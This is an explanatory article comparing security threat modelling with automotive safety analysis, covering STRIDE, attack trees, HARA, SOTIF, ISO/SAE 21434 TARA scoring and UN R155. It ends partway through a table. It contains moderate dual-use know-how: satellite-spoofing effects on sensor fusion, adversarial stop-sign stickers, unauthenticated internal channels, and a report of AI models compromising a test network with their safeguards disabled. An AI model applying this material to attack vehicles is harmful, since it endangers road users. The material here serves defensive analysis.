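# Threat modelling for autonomous vehicles: what safety engineers can borrow from security practice

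## Threat modelling and vehicle safety analysis

Threat modelling is a method for finding weaknesses in a design before anyone exploits them. Security engineers draw the system, list what could go wrong, work out who could cause each failure and what that person would need, and decide how to respond. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement by a group of practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The method comes from software, and its early examples are operating systems and email programs.

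Car makers have a separate tradition of safety analysis, which starts from parts that break and people who get hurt. For most of the car's history, it had little to do with threat modelling. Self-driving vehicles bring the two together, because software now identifies what is on the road and decides how to respond. Suppose such a car drives through a stop sign and hits a van. Someone may have tampered with the sign, low sun may have washed out the camera image, or a brake controller may have failed. The crash is the same in each case, but different engineers, working from different standards, are responsible for foreseeing each cause.

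### From the sensor to the brakes

The car approaching a stop sign will serve as the example throughout. Between the sign and the brakes lie six steps.

The first stage is sensing, in which cameras record images, lidar times laser pulses to measure distances and produces a cloud of points, and radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed. Perception then identifies objects in these data. A neural network draws a box around the sign in the camera image, labels it "stop sign" and attaches a confidence score. Localisation works out where the car is, often to within centimetres, by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and a stored map. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, including the van on the crossing road. Planning chooses a path and speed, here one that ends at the stop line. Control converts that plan into steering and braking commands.

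In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) find that every module in the chain is assumed to be able to rely on the output of the one before it. If the perception module labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a planner that keeps driving has done its own job correctly.

Using several sensors to observe the same scene offers some protection. One common arrangement matches a lidar box to a camera box when the two overlap by more than a set amount, so an object that only one sensor detects looks suspect. This is of limited help with a stop sign, because in the scheme that Khan and colleagues describe, a lidar detection consists of a box and a score, while the class label comes from the camera. Lidar can confirm that something flat stands beside the road, but not what is written on it. Attackers can also target the rule that reconciles the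 sensors, and few of the 48 studies examine it.

### How security engineers list threats

The most widely used outline for threat modelling consists of four questions. Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier led work on Microsoft's threat modelling tool, says in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) that he arrived at them between 2006 and 2014. He is particular about their wording.

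Engineers answer "What are we working on?" with a picture, usually a diagram of how data flow through the system. For the car, the six steps above would do as a first sketch. The engineers then mark the trust boundaries, the points where information passes from a source the system does not control into a part that acts on it. These include the camera lens, the satellite receiver, the map download and the radio link to the company's staff.

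Shostack deliberately keeps the question "What can go wrong?" loose, because asking "what are the threats?" leads people to argue about what counts as a threat. His third question, "What are we going to do about it?", allows a team to reduce a risk, remove the feature that causes it, accept the risk or pass it to someone else. The last question, whether the team did a good job, covers both effectiveness and efficiency. Over the longer run, Shostack would check whether security testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. This is sensible, although it measures only the threats that somebody eventually found.

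One piece of his advice fits a driving system poorly. He wants each team to model the part it is working on, and he is wary of colleagues who widen the scope to catch threats that appear only when the parts are combined, because teams can act on a smaller share of what a wider model finds. That may be reasonable for a mobile app and its server. In a driving system, however, each module relies on the output of the one before it. The perception team can treat a rare misread sign as tolerable while the planning team assumes that signs arrive correctly labelled, so neither team's model includes the crash that could result.

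Many engineers use STRIDE to structure the second question. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote this list of six kinds of threat for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. A teaching chart by Shostack pairs each kind of threat with the property it violates. For the junction, the list might read as follows.

| Kind of threat | Property at stake | At the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone puts up a false sign, or imitates a satellite signal, and the car treats it as genuine |
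| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the face of the real sign, or the record of it in the map |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | After a crash nobody can establish what the camera recorded, because the log is missing or open to editing |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider obtains the car's recordings of people at the junction |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone blinds the camera, or brings the car to a halt and keeps it there |
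| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone with access to the entertainment system gains control of the brakes |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the STRIDE categories overlap a good deal and are not a rigorous classification. For example, a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign could count as tampering, because it alters the sign, or as spoofing, because the car now reports a different sign. The overlap does little harm when STRIDE is used to prompt brainstorming, and STRIDE is still used for vehicles. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) combines it with a public catalogue of attack patterns to find threats to autonomous cars.

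STRIDE is harder to apply when the hazard is weather. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 threats to a self-driving car and classifies "spoofing snow", "spoofing rain droplets" and "fog spoofing" as tampering. It mentions that an attacker could bring a fog machine, but its remedies are heated sensors, waterproof lenses and models trained on foggy scenes, all of which an engineer would want for ordinary winter weather. The paper is slight, and some of its risk scores do not match the components it gives for them. Its awkward classification is still useful because it shows that STRIDE has no natural category for snow on a lens, a hazard that clearly belongs in the analysis.

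The founding document of threat modelling is broader than the practice, because it doesn't limit threats to the actions of enemies. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that has an undesirable effect on the system, and they reserve the word "attack" for what an intruder does. Their examples of tampering include data that a program corrupts through its own memory errors.

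An attack tree examines a single item on the list in more detail. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it underneath. Branches joined by OR are alternatives, while branches joined by AND are steps that the attacker must all complete. The analyst assigns a cost to each lowest branch and then works upward. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

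Here is a small tree for a car that stops if either its camera or its map reports a stop sign. The figures are invented and stand for hours of an attacker's effort.

- Goal: the car crosses the junction without stopping (6)
  - OR: the car has no information that it must stop (6)
    - AND: the camera system does not report a stop sign (1)
      - OR: someone covers the sign (1)
      - OR: someone alters the sign so that the model misreads it (20)
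    - AND: the map does not show a stop sign (5)
      - OR: someone picks a junction where the map is out of date (5)
      - OR: someone changes the map on the company's servers (400)
  - OR: someone sends false commands to the brakes over the car's internal network (300)

The quickest route takes 6 hours. If the company updates its maps so quickly that no junction is ever out of date, defeating the map takes 400 hours, and that whole branch rises to 401. The root rises only to 300, because attacking the brakes is now the quickest route. Defending against the quickest attack therefore adds at most the difference between its time and that of the next quickest, which the tree shows. Schneier gives a similar example, in which paying the employee who knows a safe's combination enough to resist a $20,000 bribe leads the attacker to use threats instead.

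Attack costs are of little use until the attacker is specified. Schneier observes that organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually will not resort to bribery. A threat model therefore needs to state the attacker's assumed capability, meaning their knowledge, equipment, time and access. For the stop sign, it might assume an attacker who can reach the sign for a few minutes at night, has only equipment sold in a hardware shop, has never touched the car or its software, and knows no more about its perception model than one can learn by watching such cars drive. These assumptions rule out the branches that run through the servers and the brakes.

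Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, or builds the attack on a different model and hopes it transfers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar tend to assume white-box knowledge. They also find that most studies test attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some on physical equipment. The literature therefore gives much stronger evidence that a model can be fooled than that a person with a given budget could fool a particular car on a particular road.

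### How safety engineers list failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from individual components. For each component, engineers list the ways it can fail, the cause of each failure, its effect on the surrounding system and the vehicle, and whatever would reveal the fault in time. One row for the example car might cover the heater behind the windscreen camera. If the heater burns out, the glass mists over, the perception model misses the stop sign and the car does not stop. A check on image sharpness might catch the problem first. In the traditional scheme, the team scores severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. Scores of 9, 3 and 4 give 108. The team then works through the failures from the highest product to the lowest.

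Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers individual parts thoroughly but is weaker on combinations of failures, because each row of the worksheet usually traces one failure. It also starts from a failure, so it can miss hazards that arise when every part is working. For example, a camera with a clean lens and a neural network running as trained can still misread a sign.

ISO 26262 is the International Organization for Standardization's series of standards on electrical and electronic failures in road vehicles. The part on early design, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), begins with a definition of the item under study, continues with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and ends with a concept for keeping the item safe. In the HARA, engineers combine a malfunction, such as "the brakes do not respond", with a driving situation, such as "approaching a junction with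 crossing traffic", to describe an event they can rate.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe the three parts of the rating in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction happens. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how demanding the development process must be. Combinations below A are labelled QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality processes suffice.

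The table looks intricate but reduces to a sum. For severity, exposure and controllability classes of 1 and above:

S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM.

Brake failure at the junction might rate S3 and E4. If an alert driver could normally manage the situation, controllability is C2, the ratings add up to 9 and the level is C. In a driverless taxi nobody can take over, so controllability is C3 and the level rises to D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to raise the level of some systems in this way. Each step down in exposure, such as from E4 to E3, lowers the level by one letter.

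None of this covers the misread sign, because ISO 26262 concerns malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses that gap under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022), which are of two kinds. The specification may be inadequate, as when the designers wrote "stop at stop signs" without considering a sign lying in the back of a lorry. The performance may also be inadequate, as when the model recognises most stop signs but misses one half hidden by a branch.

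An insufficiency in the software can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, a feature of the scene, makes it affect the system's behaviour. That condition could be low sun directly behind the sign or wet leaves across its lower half. Engineers look for triggering conditions within the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. This domain can be narrow, as with the hands-off driving feature Abbaspour and colleagues describe, which its makers confine to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds.

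Their example also shows how the two standards can disagree about whether an event needs further analysis. Suppose the perception system wrongly classifies the road as eligible, and the feature switches on where the driver should be steering. The event received a QM rating in the HARA, with severity S2 and controllability C2. The table gives QM for that pair only when exposure is E1 or E2, so the rating depends on the assumption that the situation is rare. The SOTIF analysis used the same S2 and C2 ratings, but ISO 21448 requires further evaluation of any hazard with both ratings above zero, whatever its exposure.

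ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous, such as a clean sign on a clear day
- Area 2: known and hazardous, such as the low sun, once someone has noticed that it blinds the camera
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

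Engineers try to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. They can improve the sensor, add another, or narrow the operational design domain so that the car does not drive west at sunset. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists the activities in order: the team finds insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, modifies the system where necessary, plans its tests, evaluates the known scenarios, evaluates the unknown ones, and then monitors the vehicles in service. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a discovery moves between the areas. A simulated layout that makes the system violate its safety limits starts in area 3, moves to area 2 when the engineers record it, and reaches area 1 once they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

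Area 3 is hard because no one can list its contents, yet the developer has to show that the risk left in it is acceptably small. Developers usually rely on statistical evidence. If a fleet or a simulator covers enough varied driving and encounters few surprises, few dangerous surprises probably remain. That inference holds only if future road conditions resemble those in the sample.

### Attack and misuse in the published scopes

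The safety standard ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. It also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and also remote assistance, where staff at a distance help the vehicle, if that assistance can lead to a safety hazard. A note in the introduction adds that foreseeable misuse does not include intentional alterations to the system's operation. The standard therefore covers a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself, but not one who modifies the car's software.

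A table in the same introduction matches causes of danger to the standards that cover them. ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. Its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a regulated procedure derived from the methods above. ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 together cover foreseeable misuse "by the user or by other road participants" and the influence of the vehicle's surroundings, which ISO takes to include other road users, weather and passive infrastructure. The concept-phase part of ISO 26262 does not mention attack in its scope, although its foreword lists references to cybersecurity among the changes made in 2018.

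Suppose a car misreads three stop signs. Rain has faded the first, which is a SOTIF problem. The second has graffiti that was not meant to affect self-driving cars. This also looks like a SOTIF problem, because the sign is passive infrastructure. The third has stickers that someone placed to fool the car. If a weakness in the perception model counts as a "vehicle security vulnerability", this sign is the cybersecurity team's responsibility. If the phrase means weaknesses in software and networks, as many security engineers would read it, the sign may be no team's responsibility. The published wording does not settle which reading is correct, but it may change, since ISO marks both safety standards as due for revision.

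Habit widens the gap between safety and security. *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, an undated post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, discusses a white paper by a dozen car makers and suppliers and remarks that their strong safety cultures generally leave out cybersecurity. It interprets the paper as an attempt by the security specialists to argue that they should be included. Some researchers have since tried to run safety and security analyses together on a single system.

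### Chosen inputs and inputs that arrive by chance

The division of labour reflects a real difference in reasoning, which the AND branch of the small tree shows. Safety engineers draw trees of the same shape, called fault trees, but with probabilities instead of hours of effort. Say the camera system misses a stop sign on one approach in 1,000, and the map lacks the sign at one junction in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so both occur on one approach in a million, and the second source of information has made missing a stop sign a thousand times less likely. An attacker, however, can look for a junction where the map is out of date and then needs only to cover the sign. The hours of effort are added, so defeating both protections takes 1 plus 5 hours.

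Exposure ratings have the same problem. A situation rated E1 because cars hardly ever meet it can become common at one street corner if somebody keeps arranging it. Attackers can also respond to a repair by looking for another weakness, unlike natural hazards such as weather.

The security engineer's figures, however, don't measure how often attacks will happen. An attack that takes six hours is easy, but ten people a year might attempt it or none, and a company deciding whether its cars are safe enough needs some idea of frequency. The assumption that failures are independent is also not always sound, even when nobody means any harm. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may be both missing from the map and half hidden behind a barrier because workers put it up that morning. An engineer looking for the easiest attack would probably find that junction, while one who multiplied the average rates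 of unmapped and hidden signs would miss it.

Threat modelling and safety analysis both produce lists of failures, and many of the entries would be the same. Threat modelling assumes that an attacker chooses the car's sensor inputs, while safety analysis assumes that they come from the environment. Tests on actual vehicles are still needed to show whether searching for the worst input an attacker could choose also finds the failures that occur by chance, and whether a ranking or remedy suited to one kind of cause is useful for the other.

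## The threat analysis required by vehicle cybersecurity rules

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile-phone connection, reached the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes, and cut the car's drive power in traffic. Its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No part of the Jeep had failed, so an analysis that starts from failed parts would have missed the route they took.

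Researchers had already proposed security methods for cars. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, begins his timeline with EVITA, a European research project of 2009. According to Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, cybersecurity became an engineering discipline covering a vehicle's whole life only after remote compromises of production cars. Two documents from 2021 set out requirements for it. ISO/SAE 21434 is the engineering standard, and UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle for sale.

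### What a manufacturer has to show

The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, first requires a manufacturer to satisfy an approval authority that it has a cyber security management system, meaning processes for finding and treating cyber risks from development until no vehicles of the type remain in use. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. Then, for each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

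An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, most of them with a matching remedy. They range from dishonest staff with access to the company's servers to infected USB sticks. One entry covers manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It could arguably also cover a stop sign doctored with a sticker to fool a camera, which is not clearly within the scope of any of the safety standards. However, the remedy listed for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not address this attack because the attacker never touches the car.

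Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so they have to pass security requirements down to their suppliers. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, says the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States is not a party to the underlying UN agreement, so American robotaxis do not need this approval at home.

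### The steps, applied to false satellite signals

Regulation 155 leaves the method of assessment open, and manufacturers commonly use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434. Take a driverless car that works out its position from a satellite receiver and from lidar, which it matches against a stored map. The software fuses the two estimates and gives more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. If *s* is the satellite error and *l* the lidar error, a standard rule is:

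satellite weight = (1/*s*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*l*²)

In an invented example, the satellite position has an error of 0.5 metres and the lidar position an error of 0.1 metres, so fusion gives the satellite estimate a weight of about 4%. False signals that shift the satellite estimate by 2 metres then move the fused position by 8 centimetres. On an open road with few landmarks, the lidar error might grow to 1 metre. The satellite weight then rises to 80%, the fused position moves by 1.6 metres, and the car steers out of its lane to correct a drift that never happened. Shen and colleagues showed in 2020, using recorded drives, that false signals could take over a fused estimate when the other sources were uncertain. Before then, fusion had looked like a defence against such signals.

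A TARA of this car would go as follows.

1. The team defines the item, the function under study and its boundary. Here that is localisation: the receiver, the lidar matching and the fusion software.
2. It identifies the assets and the property of each that needs protection. The main asset is the position estimate, and the property is its integrity.
3. It describes damage scenarios, which are harmful consequences for road users. The car crosses the centre line at speed and hits an oncoming vehicle.
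4. It describes threat scenarios, which explain how an asset could lose its protection. Someone imitates the satellite signals, and the position estimate becomes false.
5. It works out attack paths, the actions that would bring the threat about. An attacker could operate a transmitter near the car, or get a malicious program into the car that sends the fusion software false satellite readings.
6. It rates the impact of the damage on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. A head-on collision is severe.
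7. It rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the highest rating.
8. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
9. It decides on a treatment: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. If the company shares the risk, or retains it on the strength of some assumption, it records its reasons.

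The standard allows several ways of rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou list these example values from the standard.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
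| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the same thresholds. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack, and carrying it out.

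Some attacks with a "high" feasibility rating are demanding. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) describes an attack step that takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. The step scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 10 is well inside the high band.

The next table gives two ratings for the nearby transmitter attack, one for the first person to attempt it and one for someone who follows a published method. The levels are illustrative, and they are judgements, as they would be in a real TARA.

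| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 6 months, 17 | up to 1 month, 4 |
| Expertise | expert, 6 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | restricted, 3 | public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate, 4 | moderate, 4 |
| Equipment | specialised, 4 | specialised, 4 |
| Total | 34 | 15 |
| Feasibility | very low | medium |

The standard's example matrix converts feasibility and impact into the risk value. Marques and colleagues reproduce the matrix in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

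| Impact | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a severe impact, the risk value is 2 for the first attacker and 4 for the follower. A company might retain a risk of 2 but would probably act on one of 4.

Regulation 155 lists false satellite messages as a threat, with the remedy that the vehicle shall verify the authenticity of messages it receives. Many civilian satellite signals carry no authentication data, although Europe's Galileo system now broadcasts it. Where a listed remedy is not sufficient, the manufacturer has to find another. The annex suggests comparing several sources of information to counter tampered driving data, and this would also help against false satellite messages. If the software ignored the satellite position whenever it differed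 from lidar by more than a set distance, the attacker would have to deceive the lidar at the same time. That might make the equipment bespoke (7 points) and the window difficult (10). The follower's total would then rise from 15 to 24, and feasibility would drop to low and the risk value to 3.

A different scale can produce different priorities. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* uses DREAD, which averages five scores that cover both the damage an attack does and how easy it is to carry out. False satellite signals get 3.6 out of 5, slightly less than jammed signals at 3.8. Both attacks get 4 for damage, even though a car can detect that it has lost its signal but may keep driving with a false position.

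A safety engineer could also use much of the satellite analysis. Satellite signals bounce off walls between tall buildings, which can shift the estimated position even when nobody is interfering. The item, the asset and the collision are the same, and a comparison with lidar helps against both reflections and deliberate interference. The engineer cannot reuse the feasibility score, because they need to know how often reflections occur and how large an error they cause.

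### Interfaces that the diagram leaves out

A malicious program that sends false readings to the fusion software is easier to overlook than a transmitter beside the road, because the program uses an interface inside the car. Zhendong Ma argues in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* that analysts who work from architecture diagrams routinely miss such interfaces. Ma is a cybersecurity engineer at PlusAI, which sells self-driving technology and published the blog post on its website in July 2026.

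Ma's main example is a hypothetical driving system whose modules exchange messages through a software channel that any program on the same computer can open without proving its identity. An architecture diagram shows that localisation sends positions to planning, but not that the channel accepts messages from any program on the computer. A team that works through every box and arrow will produce an analysis that looks complete, but Ma calls that completeness an artefact of the documentation. He says security staff usually receive design documents and never see the code. He wants them to read it and probe the running system before they finalise the threat model.

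The rules are broader than the practice he describes. Regulation 155 requires the assessment to cover the elements of the vehicle and their interactions. Its annex lists malicious messages on the internal network, unnecessary open ports, and debugging access left over from development. ISO/SAE 21434 also provides for a vulnerability analysis of individual components, which Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025) describe as sharing a method with the TARA. A team that never examines the system in more detail than the diagram shows is therefore doing less than the two documents call for.

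However, the approval process may not catch the omission. The authority's own tests focus on risks that the assessment rated as high, so it is less likely to test an interface that the assessment left out. The annex is also less strict about internal messages. The vehicle "shall" verify messages from outside, while measures to detect malicious internal messages "should be considered".

Published attacks give Ma some indirect support. Breier and Hou examined ten studies of attacks on vehicle components and found that seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Diagrams seldom show whether such a mechanism is still open on the finished product. However, these were mostly attacks on conventional car electronics, and Ma does not count how many driving systems have the kind of open channel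 he describes.

Ma also claims that the most dangerous paths are internal, which is harder to accept. To use an open channel, an attacker first has to get a program running on the driving computer. An attack tree would put these two steps under an AND node, so protecting the outer interfaces still makes the whole path harder. He argues more persuasively that safety mechanisms designed for random faults can become targets, since anyone who can trigger a safe stop can halt the car at will.

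### Attack catalogues as a supplement

Engineers can get beyond the diagram by drawing on knowledge of how attackers work. In their October 2026 paper, Marques and colleagues combine STRIDE with CAPEC, a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A CAPEC entry can describe an attack's steps, typical severity, likelihood and required skill. An engineer who has written down "spoofing over Bluetooth" can look up specific techniques and build an attack tree from them.

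They try this on an example from ISO/SAE 21434, in which an attacker enters a car's navigation unit over Bluetooth and turns off the headlamps at night. The catalogue supplies a known attack on the way Bluetooth devices agree on an encryption key, which is more concrete than anything STRIDE would produce alone. But the search starts from a sketch of the headlamp system's architecture, so it misses any interface left out of the sketch.

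The ratings are less successful. The standard's example gives the headlamp attack a risk value of 4, and the new method gives it 3. Marques and colleagues attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that the lower figure may be more realistic. Their tables suggest that the difference comes from severity instead. Feasibility falls in the middle band under both methods, but the standard rates the resulting crash as "severe", the top of its scale, while CAPEC rates the Bluetooth attack as "high", one step below the top. CAPEC rates attack techniques in general, so its severity rating doesn't account for headlamps going out on a dark road.

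Their feasibility formula also rates an attack as more feasible when it requires more skill. It assigns 1, 3 or 5 points for likelihood and the same for required skill, then adds them, and a higher total means a more feasible attack. An attack of medium likelihood that needs little skill scores 4 and counts as "possible". If it needed a great deal of skill, it would score 8 and count as "likely". The catalogue is useful for finding attack paths, but the five-factor table is a better way to rate them. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents a tool that scores each attack method on all five factors before it rates the whole path.

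### Feasibility ratings when AI supplies the expertise

The satellite example moved from very low to medium feasibility without any change to the car. Breier and Hou found a larger swing for an attack that disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses. The attack received all four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether the method was already public. Across their examples, the points for time and expertise alone varied by up to 16, while the medium band is only 6 points wide. Under the standard, analysts rate elapsed time against what experts know on the day of the rating, so a single publication can make the rating out of date.

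A capable AI system could have a similar effect without any publication. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, that it had tested on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In the TARA table, any attack that takes less than a day scores 0 for elapsed time.

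The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error let the models start from a better position than intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. An office network also differs from a car, though it resembles the servers a manufacturer uses to send out maps and software updates. Those servers head the threat list in Regulation 155, and a false map on one of them could reach every car in the fleet.

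techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* offers some reassurance. It summarises a November 2026 review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, which had seen no real attack in which AI enabled a new class of attack. The review expects AI mainly to speed up existing techniques and let attackers use them on a larger scale. For a TARA this is little comfort, because the method rates known attack paths by the effort they take. If that effort falls, the ratings are wrong even though the list of threats is still correct.

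Low and very low feasibility ratings are vulnerable to AI assistance. A low rating starts at 20 points, and window of opportunity and equipment together contribute at most 19, so every such rating depends on the attacker lacking time, expertise or knowledge of the item. AI can supply at least some of these. Suppose an AI system lets a layman prepare the satellite attack within a week from public information. The total would be 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 9, so feasibility would be high and the risk value would be 5. No one has demonstrated this against a fused localisation system, and the attacker would still need a transmitter and a place near the car. The table also has no entry for a layman with an expert assistant, so two analysts could easily score that person 6 points apart.

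The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, Help Net Security reports. He expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current, but yearly reports and three-year certificates are slow by comparison, and a car approved this year may still be on the road in 2040. Forecasting is not much help either. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy was wrong, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

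Czekster warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it, and he would like software to generate the models continuously. Breier and Hou propose a rule for hardware attacks that is easier to adopt. Until tests confirm how difficult an attack step is on the particular design, the analyst scores the step as if the attacker already had the method. In the satellite example, this rule would have given a risk value of 4 from the start, and the manufacturer would have had reason to add the comparison with lidar before anyone published the attack.

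## A joint safety and security analysis of camera perception

Car makers use hazard analysis (HARA) for safety and threat analysis (TARA) for security. Both begin by defining a system and end with goals for protecting it, so a team can run them side by side. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) do this for the neural network that interprets a car's camera images in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They tested no vehicle and based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. The paper is still worth reading closely because its two sets of tables show which questions from one method make sense in the other.

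### Five weaknesses and three assets

The list of weaknesses comes from Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*.

- Lack of generalisation: the network performs badly on scenes unlike its training data, such as an overturned lorry.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs so much computing power that its results may arrive late. Shrinking it usually costs accuracy or robustness.
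- Lack of explainability: developers cannot trace why the network produced an output, which makes errors hard to find and fix.
- Lack of plausibility: the network can be confident about something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
- Lack of robustness: small changes to an image make the network get it wrong. An adversarial example exploits this on purpose.

Poor generalisation and poor robustness overlap, since both show up when the input changes. Pavlitska and colleagues also separate weaknesses caused by poor data or training, which developers can often fix, from those caused by the way neural networks work.

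Both analyses define the item as a perception module that receives camera images and sends the planner either a list of detected objects or a map that labels each part of the image as road, vehicle, person and so on. The car has at least Level 3 automation, meaning it drives itself but may ask a driver to take over.

For the TARA, Pavlitska and colleagues name six assets and keep three: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs. They drop the network's software environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model because, they say, the five weaknesses do not directly affect these assets. Dropping the pipeline is awkward because one of their high-risk threats is an attacker who slips manipulated images into the training data. They list this threat under the behaviour of the network, so the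 analysis has no separate entry for the pipeline through which the images arrive.

Their security ratings use three levels instead of the points in the standard's five-factor table.

| Weakness | Threat | Feasibility and the reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An unseen object makes the network fail | Medium: rare input | High |
| Generalisation | A shift in the data makes it miss objects | Medium: rare input | High |
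| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Efficiency | Late outputs affect planning | Low: internal issue | Low |
| Explainability | An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
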